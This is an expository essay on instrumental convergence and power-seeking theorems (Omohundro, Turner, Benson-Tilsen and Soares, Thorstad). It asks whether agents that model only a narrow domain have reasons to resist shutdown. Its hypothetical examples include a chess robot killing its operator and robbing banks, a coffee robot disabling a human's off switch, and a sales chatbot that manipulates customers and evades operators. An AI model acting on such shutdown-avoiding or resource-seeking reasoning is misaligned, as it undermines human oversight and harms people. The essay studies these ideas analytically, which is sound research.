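# Whether power-seeking incentives reach beyond the world an agent models

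## The chess machine and the off switch

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. It is one of the main reasons people worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might resist human control. Most discussions of it concern machines that understand the world around them, but many AI systems do not. A chess engine searches through board positions and a circuit-design program searches through layouts of components; neither needs a description of the room it runs in. Since 2008, people have argued over whether such a system has any reason to seek power outside its own domain, often using a chess machine as the example.

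The chess machine example comes from Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. In a talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he told fellow researchers that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, and would try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he condensed the argument to the claim that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off. He remembered listeners at earlier lectures standing up "red in the face" to object.

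Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked the example out more fully. His robot has a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so that outcome scores very low, and a robot that maximises its expected score will adopt the subgoal of preventing it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its utility function doesn't penalise murder. The robot also needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

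The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values (things worth having as means) would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because nobody says a person has a drive to fill out a tax return, even if filing it is useful. In this debate, "power" is shorthand for survival, resources and open options, meaning a wide range of outcomes the agent can still reach. Later theorems about power-seeking centre on open options.

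How broadly the thesis applies is still disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test it on agents with randomly selected desires and found certain biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping present desires. A separate dispute, over the chess machine, is whether the machine would have any reason to act to stay on if staying on would help it win.

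### The chess-engine reply

Actual chess engines do none of the things on Omohundro's list. No engine resists when someone switches it off just before it delivers mate, although it cannot win once it is off. Human Progress published this observation in an essay sceptical of the whole thesis.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that designers define the space a chess engine searches, and that the goal of winning has meaning only within that space. More computing power lets the engine search the space further but does not produce strategies about objects outside it, so on this view stepping outside is impossible by definition. The post says it begs the question to object that someone might write a chess program with a wider search space. If engineers teach chess to a military drone that can already identify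 and kill combatants, the post argues, they should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar point by asking how a chess program could ever leave the frame of a digital 8 × 8 board when it "knows nothing about the rest of the world", including its own workings and what the pieces look like. They also ask why existing superhuman game-playing systems, such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, pose no existential risk if the danger requires only skill at reaching a goal.

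### What a machine plans over

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a *goal*, and a goal is whatever outcome those choices favour. Neither term implies feelings or a survival instinct. (Responsible Intelligent Systems doubts that a chess program has goals in the human sense, but accepts the word as a useful way of talking.) Designers usually write the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens, such as 1 for a checkmate and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. *Planning* means predicting the results of the available actions and choosing the action whose predicted results score best.

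The usual formal setting for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, usually a reward function, and transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which give the chance that the next state is *s*′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. Chess against an opponent with fixed habits fits this well, with positions as states and legal moves as actions. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward.

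Those states can describe either the agent's model or the true environment. The *agent's model* is the set of states, actions and transitions that the agent uses to predict the results of its actions when it plans. The *true environment* is everything its actions can affect, whether or not the agent represents it. A chess engine's model contains a board, pieces and rules. Its true environment also includes a processor, a power supply and an operator who can unplug it. These belong to the *outside world*, the part of the true environment beyond the agent's intended subject.

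A well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell shows how much the difference matters. He offered it in a 2019 exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the example, a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. Its MDP also contains a human who has some chance of switching the robot off, and a button that lets the robot switch off the human. Russell claims that the optimal policy must include pressing the button.

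Suppose the reward for delivering coffee is 1, and the human switches the robot off on the way with probability *p*. Going straight for the coffee has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, while pressing the button first has an expected reward of 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, provided the detour doesn't reduce the reward. If the detour reduces it by *c*, the robot should press only when *p* is greater than *c*. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows, similarly, that a robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its own off switch, except where the human is perfectly rational.

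In both examples, the robot's model includes the human and the switch. If we remove the human and the button from the coffee robot's model but leave the real kitchen unchanged, the robot predicts a reward of 1 for simply going to get the coffee. With no button in its model, it can't expect to gain anything from one. The person in the kitchen may still switch it off with probability *p*, but *p* no longer appears in the robot's calculation.

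Part of the 2019 exchange was a misunderstanding about what the MDP was supposed to represent. Zador objected that attacking humans would be a poor strategy, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that he had only described the best policy in the MDP as he had defined it. Zador was talking about the true environment and Russell about a small formal one, and each was right about the one he meant. LeCun's objections were more about the goal. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective.

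In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alexander Turner complained that the participants should have first specified a task environment representing the real world, then argued about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal there, or that a system learns to seek it. That would have helped, but it would still have ignored differences between the real world and the world the agent models, and a chess engine's model leaves out nearly everything in the real world. Turner later added a warning to the piece against treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. Reward shapes the system during training, but what the trained system pursues is a separate question.

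### Three questions

"Would a chess machine want to stay on?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether outside power would in fact help an agent depends on the agent's goal and its true environment. It would clearly help a chess engine, because an engine can't win games while it is turned off, and more processing time generally allows a deeper search and better moves. Omohundro is right about this, and the chess-engine reply is compatible with it.

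Nothing in an ordinary chess engine's model implies that power outside the game would help it, because the model contains no power supply and no action that would protect one. Proponents of the thesis have tended to assume that an agent's model does imply this, sometimes explicitly. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) say that a paperclip-making system would have a strong incentive to preserve itself "assuming that the system predicts" fewer paperclips if something destroyed it. Bostrom writes that agents become more likely to recognise instrumental values as their intelligence increases, but he allows that even a superintelligent agent could lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro relied on a system having some ability to model the future effects of its actions. A chess engine has plenty of that ability,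 but only for effects on the board.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the same inference for a different reason. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into "Goal Realization", the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad doubts that the first leads to the second because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this to off switches, arguing that evidence that survival serves one goal does not show that it serves everything the agent cares about. The chess engine has a single goal and no scruples. The inference fails in its case because its model leaves out the useful thing, and more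 ruthless goals would not change that.

An agent's actions nearly always affect the outside world, even when its plans do not extend there. A long search draws electricity and heats a processor. If a chess engine plays brilliantly, its owner may buy it better hardware, and the engine then has more resources although it never planned to get them. These are *side effects*, results that played no part in why the agent chose the action. Side effects can do harm or add to a system's power, but they differ from plans in a way that matters for safety. An agent that plans to stay on will look for another way when someone blocks its first attempt, whereas an engine that happens to attract better hardware will not try anything else when its owner stops buying.

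### Agents with one subject

A *domain-restricted agent* is meant to represent and plan over one limited subject, such as a board game or a physics simulator. It might be far better than any human at that subject, and people could use its moves or designs, but none of the plans it considered would include its operators. A badly chosen goal would also do less damage, because the murderous step in Omohundro's story requires both a utility function that doesn't account for murder and a robot that can represent a roboticist.

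A narrow goal does not provide this protection. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, and argues that it would still have reason to harvest resources from everywhere else, both to calculate better uses for that volume and to defend it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the point formally. They divide the universe into regions, call an agent indifferent to a region when its utility does not depend on what happens there, and show that such an agent may still act in the region to obtain resources for use elsewhere. Their agent, however, picks the best strategy available across all the regions, including those it is indifferent to. Omohundro's chess robot is similar, since its goal is limited to chess but its model of the world includes banks, whereas a chess engine models only the game.

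To some extent, then, the two sides have different machines in mind. Müller and Cannon list some thoughts that a superintelligent Go player might have, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that these are exactly the thoughts that followers of Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. But his player is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, exceeding humans in virtually every domain, and so it knows about off switches by assumption. AlphaGo does not. (Language models that play chess are another case again, since they learn from text about computers as well as about chess.)

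The two sides also disagree about whether a very capable machine can stay like the chess engine, so their dispute is not entirely a misunderstanding. Omohundro expected learning and self-improvement to push almost every sufficiently powerful system towards the same architecture, and he thought that an intelligent system would treat any barrier its designers put up as another problem to solve. An agent can treat a barrier as a problem only if the barrier appears in its model, so this argument assumes a system that already represents something of its own situation. The argument from search spaces assumes that the space stays as the designers defined it. That assumption is safe enough for an engine whose programmers wrote out the rules of chess by hand, but much less safe for a system that builds its model from data, because nobody has listed what that model may contain.

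## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner complained that nobody in the 2019 debate had specified an environment and then worked out how likely power-seeking is to be optimal in it. Turner, Smith and colleagues do this for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They take an MDP without its reward function and work out what the optimal policies look like across all the reward functions it could have. They prove that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

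### How they measure power

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They give each state a number, which they call POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*∗(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. *V*∗(*s*, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best possible policy collects from *s* onwards. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. To find a state's POWER, we draw many reward functions, work out how well a perfect agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results.

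The rest of the formula makes two corrections. It subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward just for starting where it is, which involves no control over the future. It also multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ because the total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplication turns the total back into an average per step.

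Suppose an agent in a start state has two actions. One leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The other leads to a hub, from which it can go to any of three end states, where it stays for good. Each state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent always collects the same reward, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. From the hub, a perfect agent goes to the end state with the highest reward. The highest of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the POWER of the hub is 3/4. In Turner and colleagues' terms, going to the hub *seeks power* compared with shutting down, because the hub has higher POWER.

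If γ is close to 1, the step spent in the hub hardly matters, so the optimal action is the one that leads to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Take four distinct rewards, say 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. The agent should shut down in the 6 where the shutdown state gets 0.9, and go to the hub in the other 18.

The result depends on how heavily the agent weights future rewards. At γ = 0 it maximizes only the reward of the next state, and the hub is no more likely than the shutdown state to have the higher reward.

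### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 3/4 come from the uniform distribution. Under a distribution that always assigns a reward of 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to every other state, shutdown would have the highest POWER, so we could learn little about goals in general from a theorem about one convenient distribution.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by permuting rewards. A reward function on a finite set of states is a list of numbers, one per state, and a permutation assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all lists that permuting it can produce. In their sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions support the claim as contradict it.

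The proof works by swapping. Take any list that makes shutdown the best choice in the example. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than every end state. If we swap its reward with that of the first end state, going to the hub becomes the best choice. Two different lists never become the same list under this swap, so the orbit must contain at least as many lists that favour the hub as lists that favour shutdown. (The example has six states in all, so there are 720 ways to assign six distinct rewards. With a patient enough agent, 540 of them favour the hub, which is the same three-quarters as 18 out of 24.)

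This sense of "most" is demanding because the claim has to hold in every orbit, whatever reward values we start with. But a tie is enough to satisfy it, and it counts every permutation equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good reward functions, so some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others.

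Swaps work when the options on one side contain a *copy* of the options on the other. We can then relabel states so that every future available on the side with fewer options becomes one available on the side with more. Turner and colleagues prove one version of their result for every discount rate, but few environments meet its conditions. The hub example doesn't meet them, because the route through the hub takes an extra step and relabelling can't remove that step.

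Their broader result does cover the example. It concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only the states they end up in matter. If there are several states where such an agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without stopping there for good. But a shutdown state has no exit, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to dodge a nearby ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the real scoring system.

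### What the proofs leave open

The theorems assume a finite MDP, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

The theorems also require the environment to have the right symmetries. At many forks, neither side contains a copy of the other, so the theorems don't rank them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found a similar gap in decision trees with any utility function over the final outcomes. He proved that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is generally useful often doesn't help predict a choice. He thinks it helps more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

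The claim that optimal policies tend to seek power is not true by definition, and it is false in some environments. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can move to a state that gives access to three end states or to another that gives access to only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet moving to the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the extra end state is the best of the three.

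Nor do the theorems predict what a particular agent will do. If an agent's reward function puts the highest number on shutdown, the agent should shut down, and it makes no difference that most shuffled versions of that function would favour the hub. (Thorstad builds one of his main criticisms on this.)

The step from keeping options open to harming people is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs premises that the proofs don't supply, including that the AI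 plans over the world at all.

### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They argue that power-seeking depends on whether we can redirect an agent by changing its goal. They call a decision rule *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some way of shuffling the goal makes it choose from the second set whenever it would have chosen from the first.

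In one example, a simplified Pac-Man game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry or he gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires him to survive. In general, if *n* shuffles each redirect the agent, and no two of them ever produce the same goal, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in every orbit favour the second set or are indifferent. The hub example has three such shuffles, one for each end state, so the bound is again three-quarters. The earlier paper had guaranteed only half and conjectured that a larger set of options would give a stronger tendency.

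The result covers agents that merely choose better outcomes more often than worse ones, agents that accept anything above a threshold, and even agents that try to minimise utility. A utility-minimising Pac-Man also avoids the ghost in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require him to survive. The theorem depends mostly on the number of outcomes on each side and assumes very little about how the agent reasons.

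The theorem does require that the agent can reach those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of rewards will make it learn to leave, so it isn't retargetable toward outcomes outside that room, and the theorem doesn't apply. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, to be highly retargetable.

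Turner and colleagues had already made a related point with a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Options that the agent doesn't know how to reach therefore add nothing to its POWER. In their example, a left branch leads to two end states and a right branch to three, but two of those three are almost impossible to find because each requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, a perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has learned by trying actions at random will almost certainly know about both end states on the left and only one on the right, so its POWER is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. The right branch therefore scores higher on the first measure but lower on the second.

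Another gap is that training does not pick an agent's goal at random from all possible reward functions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the goals under which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal, called the *training-compatible goal set*. In the game CoinRun, the coin sits at the end of the level throughout training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, which lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

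Suppose the trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. It never visited the states ahead during training, so shuffling their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly and collect their rewards each time. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these repeatable states makes it optimal to carry on. With *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal under *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 99% when *n* is 99.

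The proof requires non-negative rewards, a high enough discount rate and a new situation from which the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned a goal at all, and that every goal compatible with training is equally likely to be the one it learned. The assumption of equal likelihood is the hardest to accept, because training can favour some goals over others even when they all fit the data. We can't work out which ones it favours by counting the compatible goals.

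### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares fix a single utility function, rather than counting goals, and work out when an agent with that function is bound to take resources from a region it is indifferent to.

At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and divides a stock of resources among the regions, because some actions require particular resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. Regions affect one another only through the shared stock.

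A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it takes to build them. Suppose a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The result also holds when the agent cares about the region's state, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that state could matter to the agent.

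In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits that start as 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, the agent gets a point for every 1 in the first region at the end, and all the bits there start as 0. Using the first region alone, the best it can do is burn two bits and flip the other two, for 2 points. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it can flip all four in the first and get 4 points. So it destroys the second region, although it has no preference about what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask us to suppose that humans live in the region the agent doesn't care about.

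If the universe stays the same but the agent's model leaves out the second region, the agent compares only strategies for the first region, and the best of these scores 2. Energy from the second region would still be worth 2 extra points to the agent, but it never considers burning that region.

Not caring about a region is therefore very different from not representing it. Indifference changes how the agent scores its strategies but still lets it consider those that take the region's resources, while leaving the region out of the model removes those strategies from consideration. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have notation for the strategies that remain, which are those feasible in a universe "obtained by ignoring all regions not in L", where L is any chosen set of regions. They use it to calculate the best score without the region's resources, which their theorem needs as a baseline. An agent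 that doesn't represent the region gets this baseline score. They don't study such an agent, and they acknowledge that assuming perfect maximisation amounts to assuming a more or less omniscient agent.

In the Bit Universe, a region missing from the agent's plans stays untouched because the agent's actions elsewhere can't affect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real regions are not isolated this way. An agent can therefore still damage a region it doesn't represent, as a side effect of what it does elsewhere.

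The same distinction appears in Turner and colleagues' setting. Suppose the hub itself gives no reward. A patient agent should still go there in 18 of the 24 cases, because the hub leads to the end states. If we delete the hub and everything beyond it from the agent's model, the agent can plan only for shutdown, no matter how many end states really exist.

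## Which states the theorems apply to

In the hub example, most reward functions favour going to the hub only because three of the four places where a patient agent can end up lie beyond it. Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected to Turner's work on the grounds that counting states differently could change the result. Suppose a student writes down everything they do in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state, and every state has equal POWER. If we leave the blog out, some states have more POWER than others, although nothing important has changed.

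Turner used to accept that the theorems depend on subjective choices of this kind. In the blog post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he argues that they don't.

### How designers fix the states

An agent's designers choose a state encoding, which determines what differences in the world count as different states for the agent. The states might be all the images a camera can produce, or all the screens that can appear in Pac-Man. The designers also choose what the agent's outputs do, for example by sending numbers from 1 to 10 to a set of motors. The world then determines what the agent receives after each output. If that depends only on the current state and the latest action, the result is an MDP that is fully determined by these design choices and the world.

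Turner tests this on Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour avoiding a nearby ghost because being caught leads to a single game-over state. He argues that calling this state 5 googolplex different states would be a false factual claim about the encoding. It would mean that someone could, in theory, write a reward function that told all those states apart. If that were true, he says, most reward functions would favour running straight into the ghost.

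The state encoding can greatly change how often shutting down is best. Suppose the machine in the hub example has a dial with nine positions, which the agent sets as it shuts down, and the encoding records the position. Shutdown then leads to nine possible end states instead of one, while the hub still leads to three. The highest of the twelve rewards is equally likely to fall on any of these states, so shutting down is best in 9/12, or 3/4, of the possible orderings, compared with 1/4 without the dial.

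The extra states have this effect only if the agent can choose among them. If the dial spins at random during shutdown, the agent can expect only the average of the nine rewards. With uniform rewards, the best of the three end states beyond the hub exceeds that average with probability 31/36, so the agent has more reason to avoid shutdown than it had without a dial.

The same counting can produce very strong tendencies in larger environments. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over Pac-Man's states makes it optimal to die immediately. That figure depends on an encoding that records many ways the game can continue.

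Another commenter, Adam, thought Turner had only moved the arbitrary choice, since somebody still has to pick the encoding. Pac-Man could be encoded with just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving. With one end state for being caught and one for surviving, there would be no tendency either way. Adam expected designers to avoid such a crude encoding because they want good play, and to avoid recording unread blogs because they want simplicity. Turner agreed that more than one encoding is possible, but claimed that once we know which one an agent has, its MDP is a matter of fact. He also thought it plausible that the choice would make little difference in practice, but he didn't argue for that, and the dial shows that it can make a large difference in principle.

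Turner's MDP is not the same thing as the agent's model. He says in the comments that he isn't using "model" to mean the agent's own picture of the world. His MDP combines the agent's encodings with the way the world really responds, so an optimal policy for it is optimal under the real transition probabilities. (He does leave out hardware failures in the computer running Pac-Man, which he thinks are too rare to matter during training.)

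### The sales chatbot

Ofer then proposed a chatbot that sells things. Each state is all the text the customer and the chatbot have written so far, and the chatbot can keep sending messages after the customer closes the browser window.

Every message makes the text longer, so the chatbot can never return to an earlier state or reach the same state by two routes. It can also always write another message. If it has two possible messages at each turn, three turns give eight possible sequences, four for each opening message, so neither opening leaves it with more options. Ofer and Turner agreed that, if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state in this MDP has the same POWER.

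Turner saw no problem with that, but Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies in the text MDP have no such tendency. He thought that Ofer had switched from an MDP of the text to an MDP of the real world without saying so. Real-world resources are irrelevant to the agent in the text MDP, he said, because they "aren't observable and they don't affect transition probabilities." He added that if the chatbot could be shut down for writing something strange, the options would no longer be equal and neither would POWER.

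Ofer had a different MDP in mind, one in which each state fixes the position of every atom in a world like ours. To avoid the problem of a computer that is part of the world it acts on, he supposed that the chatbot's messages appear in that world by magic. Turner thought this made no difference, because nothing that happens in such a world can take away the chatbot's ability to produce messages, so it can't gain or lose power in his sense. If each sequence of messages also leads to a different state, the options form the same tree as before.

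Ofer answered by giving the chatbot a particular goal, to maximise the money the customer pays. Suppose one message starts a process that hacks a bank and sends the company trillions of dollars. Someone at the bank might notice and shut the process down. The chatbot could still write any message, but the payments would stop, so an optimal policy for this goal would try to prevent the interference.

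I think Turner and Ofer were both right about the goals they were discussing. Turner meant most reward functions over the states, and a goal about payments is only one of them. Ofer meant the goals people are likely to give an AI, and he wanted to give simple goals more weight than complicated ones. A goal can give an agent strong reasons to take control even when most other reward functions over the same states do not.

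### The action logger

Ofer next argued that equal POWER can't be evidence that an agent has no reason to seek power. Any environment, however complex, can be given a device that records all the agent's actions and affects nothing else. If the record is part of the state and the agent always has the same number of actions, every state again has equal POWER. Ofer found it absurd that a passive recorder could remove the agent's reasons to seek power.

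In a small example, an agent chooses whether to shut down or stay on, then presses a left or a right button. The buttons do nothing if the machine is off. There is one end state with the machine off and two with it on, so staying on is best in 2/3 of reward orderings. If a logger records which button the agent pressed, the "off" state splits in two. Each choice then leads to two end states, and staying on is best in only half the orderings.

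Turner accepted this result but pointed out that the logger also changes which reward functions we count. The original ones did not depend on the log, so if we carry them over unchanged, they give both "off" states the same reward, and staying on is still best in 2/3 of cases. The new reward functions can depend on the log, which makes it easy to reward any sequence of actions, including pointless ones. Turner expects the goals people give AI systems to have much more structure than that, so he still expects power-seeking in practice.

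Ofer asked why a log should be special, when a security camera in a robot's room would do the same job. Turner replied that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once something destroys the agent, whereas the imaginary logger keeps recording. Ofer pointed out that in a deterministic world whose history can be worked out from its present state, the world itself is nearly always a complete log. The exchange ended there. Turner's answer explains why the logger doesn't affect ordinary goals, but it means that for a very detailed state encoding, we learn little from a claim about "most reward functions" until we say which details the agent's goal is likely to depend on.

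### Limited states and limited knowledge

Turner gave two reasons why the chatbot isn't concerned with real-world resources: it can't observe them, and they don't affect the transition probabilities. The first can be true without the second. Designers can restrict the chatbot's states to text, but real customers have bank accounts, relatives and fears that affect what they write next.

Suppose the chatbot gets a reward of 1 when the words "payment confirmed" appear. An ordinary sales pitch produces them 10% of the time, and a message that frightens customers into borrowing money from their families produces them 30% of the time. A chatbot that has learned both figures from real conversations will send the frightening message. The loans are a means to the reward, even though the chatbot's states contain no families or loans, only text that tends to follow other text.

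The chatbot could avoid its operators in the same way. Suppose one message leads to a sale in half the conversations that continue, but operators end 40% of the conversations in which it appears, so its overall success rate is 30%. A milder message leads to a sale 40% of the time, and operators never end a conversation because of it. The chatbot should choose the milder message, and the only information it needs about the operators is how often the text stops.

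Even the agreed claim that POWER is equal everywhere in the text MDP holds only if customers are equally predictable whatever the chatbot writes. Suppose the chatbot has one message left and two to choose from, and the reward for each possible reply is uniform between 0 and 1. If it knows how the customer will reply to each message, its POWER is 2/3. If each message instead gets one of two replies at random, it can choose only between two average rewards, and its POWER falls to about 0.62. Given a choice between these two situations, about 59% of reward functions favour the predictable customer.

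An agent's knowledge can also change while the states stay the same. Turner and colleagues give an example with five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find. The agent's POWER at the starting state is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach only the other three end states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

A text-only state still restricts the chatbot. It can follow events outside the conversation only as far as the text reveals them, and if every conversation starts from a blank page, it can't keep track of money or allies from one to the next. Two customers with identical transcripts may also have very different bank balances, in which case the text is not strictly a Markov state. (Turner thinks his argument extends to environments that the agent can only partly observe.)

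An ordinary chess engine has both limits, because its states are board positions and its predictions come from the rules of chess. If designers kept the states but replaced the rule-based predictions with statistics from games against people, the engine could learn to choose positions in which tired opponents resign too early. It would then exploit tiredness, even though its states would still contain only pieces and squares.

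### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad uses the counting of states to argue against the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Nothing harmful happens there, and the states might correspond to internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

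Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and value them alike. He has some sympathy with that answer, but defenders who give it must give up the counting argument that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

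One possible reply is that an agent could count sheep anywhere. Suppose the agent in the dial example can set the dial wherever it goes. There are still nine end states on the shutdown side but now 27 beyond the hub, so going to the hub is again best in 3/4 of the orderings. Going to Dreamland is best for most reward functions only if it offers distinctions that the agent can't also make outside. Designers could build an encoding like that, so this reply limits Thorstad's example without refuting it.

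The easy fix has a more practical weakness, which is that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A robot rewarded only for delivering coffee gets no reward in Dreamland, however many sheep it can count there, so Dreamland wouldn't remove its reason to avoid shutdown. The same fact helps with Thorstad's other option, because we can count only the differences that are relevant to a goal, and every state in Dreamland is equally worthless for the coffee robot. That restores the reason to avoid shutdown, but the argument now depends on an assumption about goals, which Thorstad says the theorems lack.

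Tarsney defends the value of survival without relabelling any states. He compares the sets of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from its absence. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing and others by acting, so survival usually gives it a larger set. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as it might when the agent gains money or computing power, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept some small risk to get it.

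This argument does not imply that agents will tend to go to Dreamland, because the outcomes available there need not include those available outside. It assumes that doing nothing has the same result as being switched off. As Tarsney says, this is an idealisation, because an idle machine still uses electricity and its operators may react to it. He also says that in real choices, the lotteries available after one option rarely include all those available after the other, because most actions rule something out.

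### Shuffled values

Thorstad's other main objection builds on the point that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He considers a more charitable reading of the theorems, on which an agent that favours shutdown is lucky to do so because slightly different training could easily have shuffled its values. He replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list gives 24 ways to assign four values, and 18 of them favour a crime. That is the same fraction that favours the hub, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

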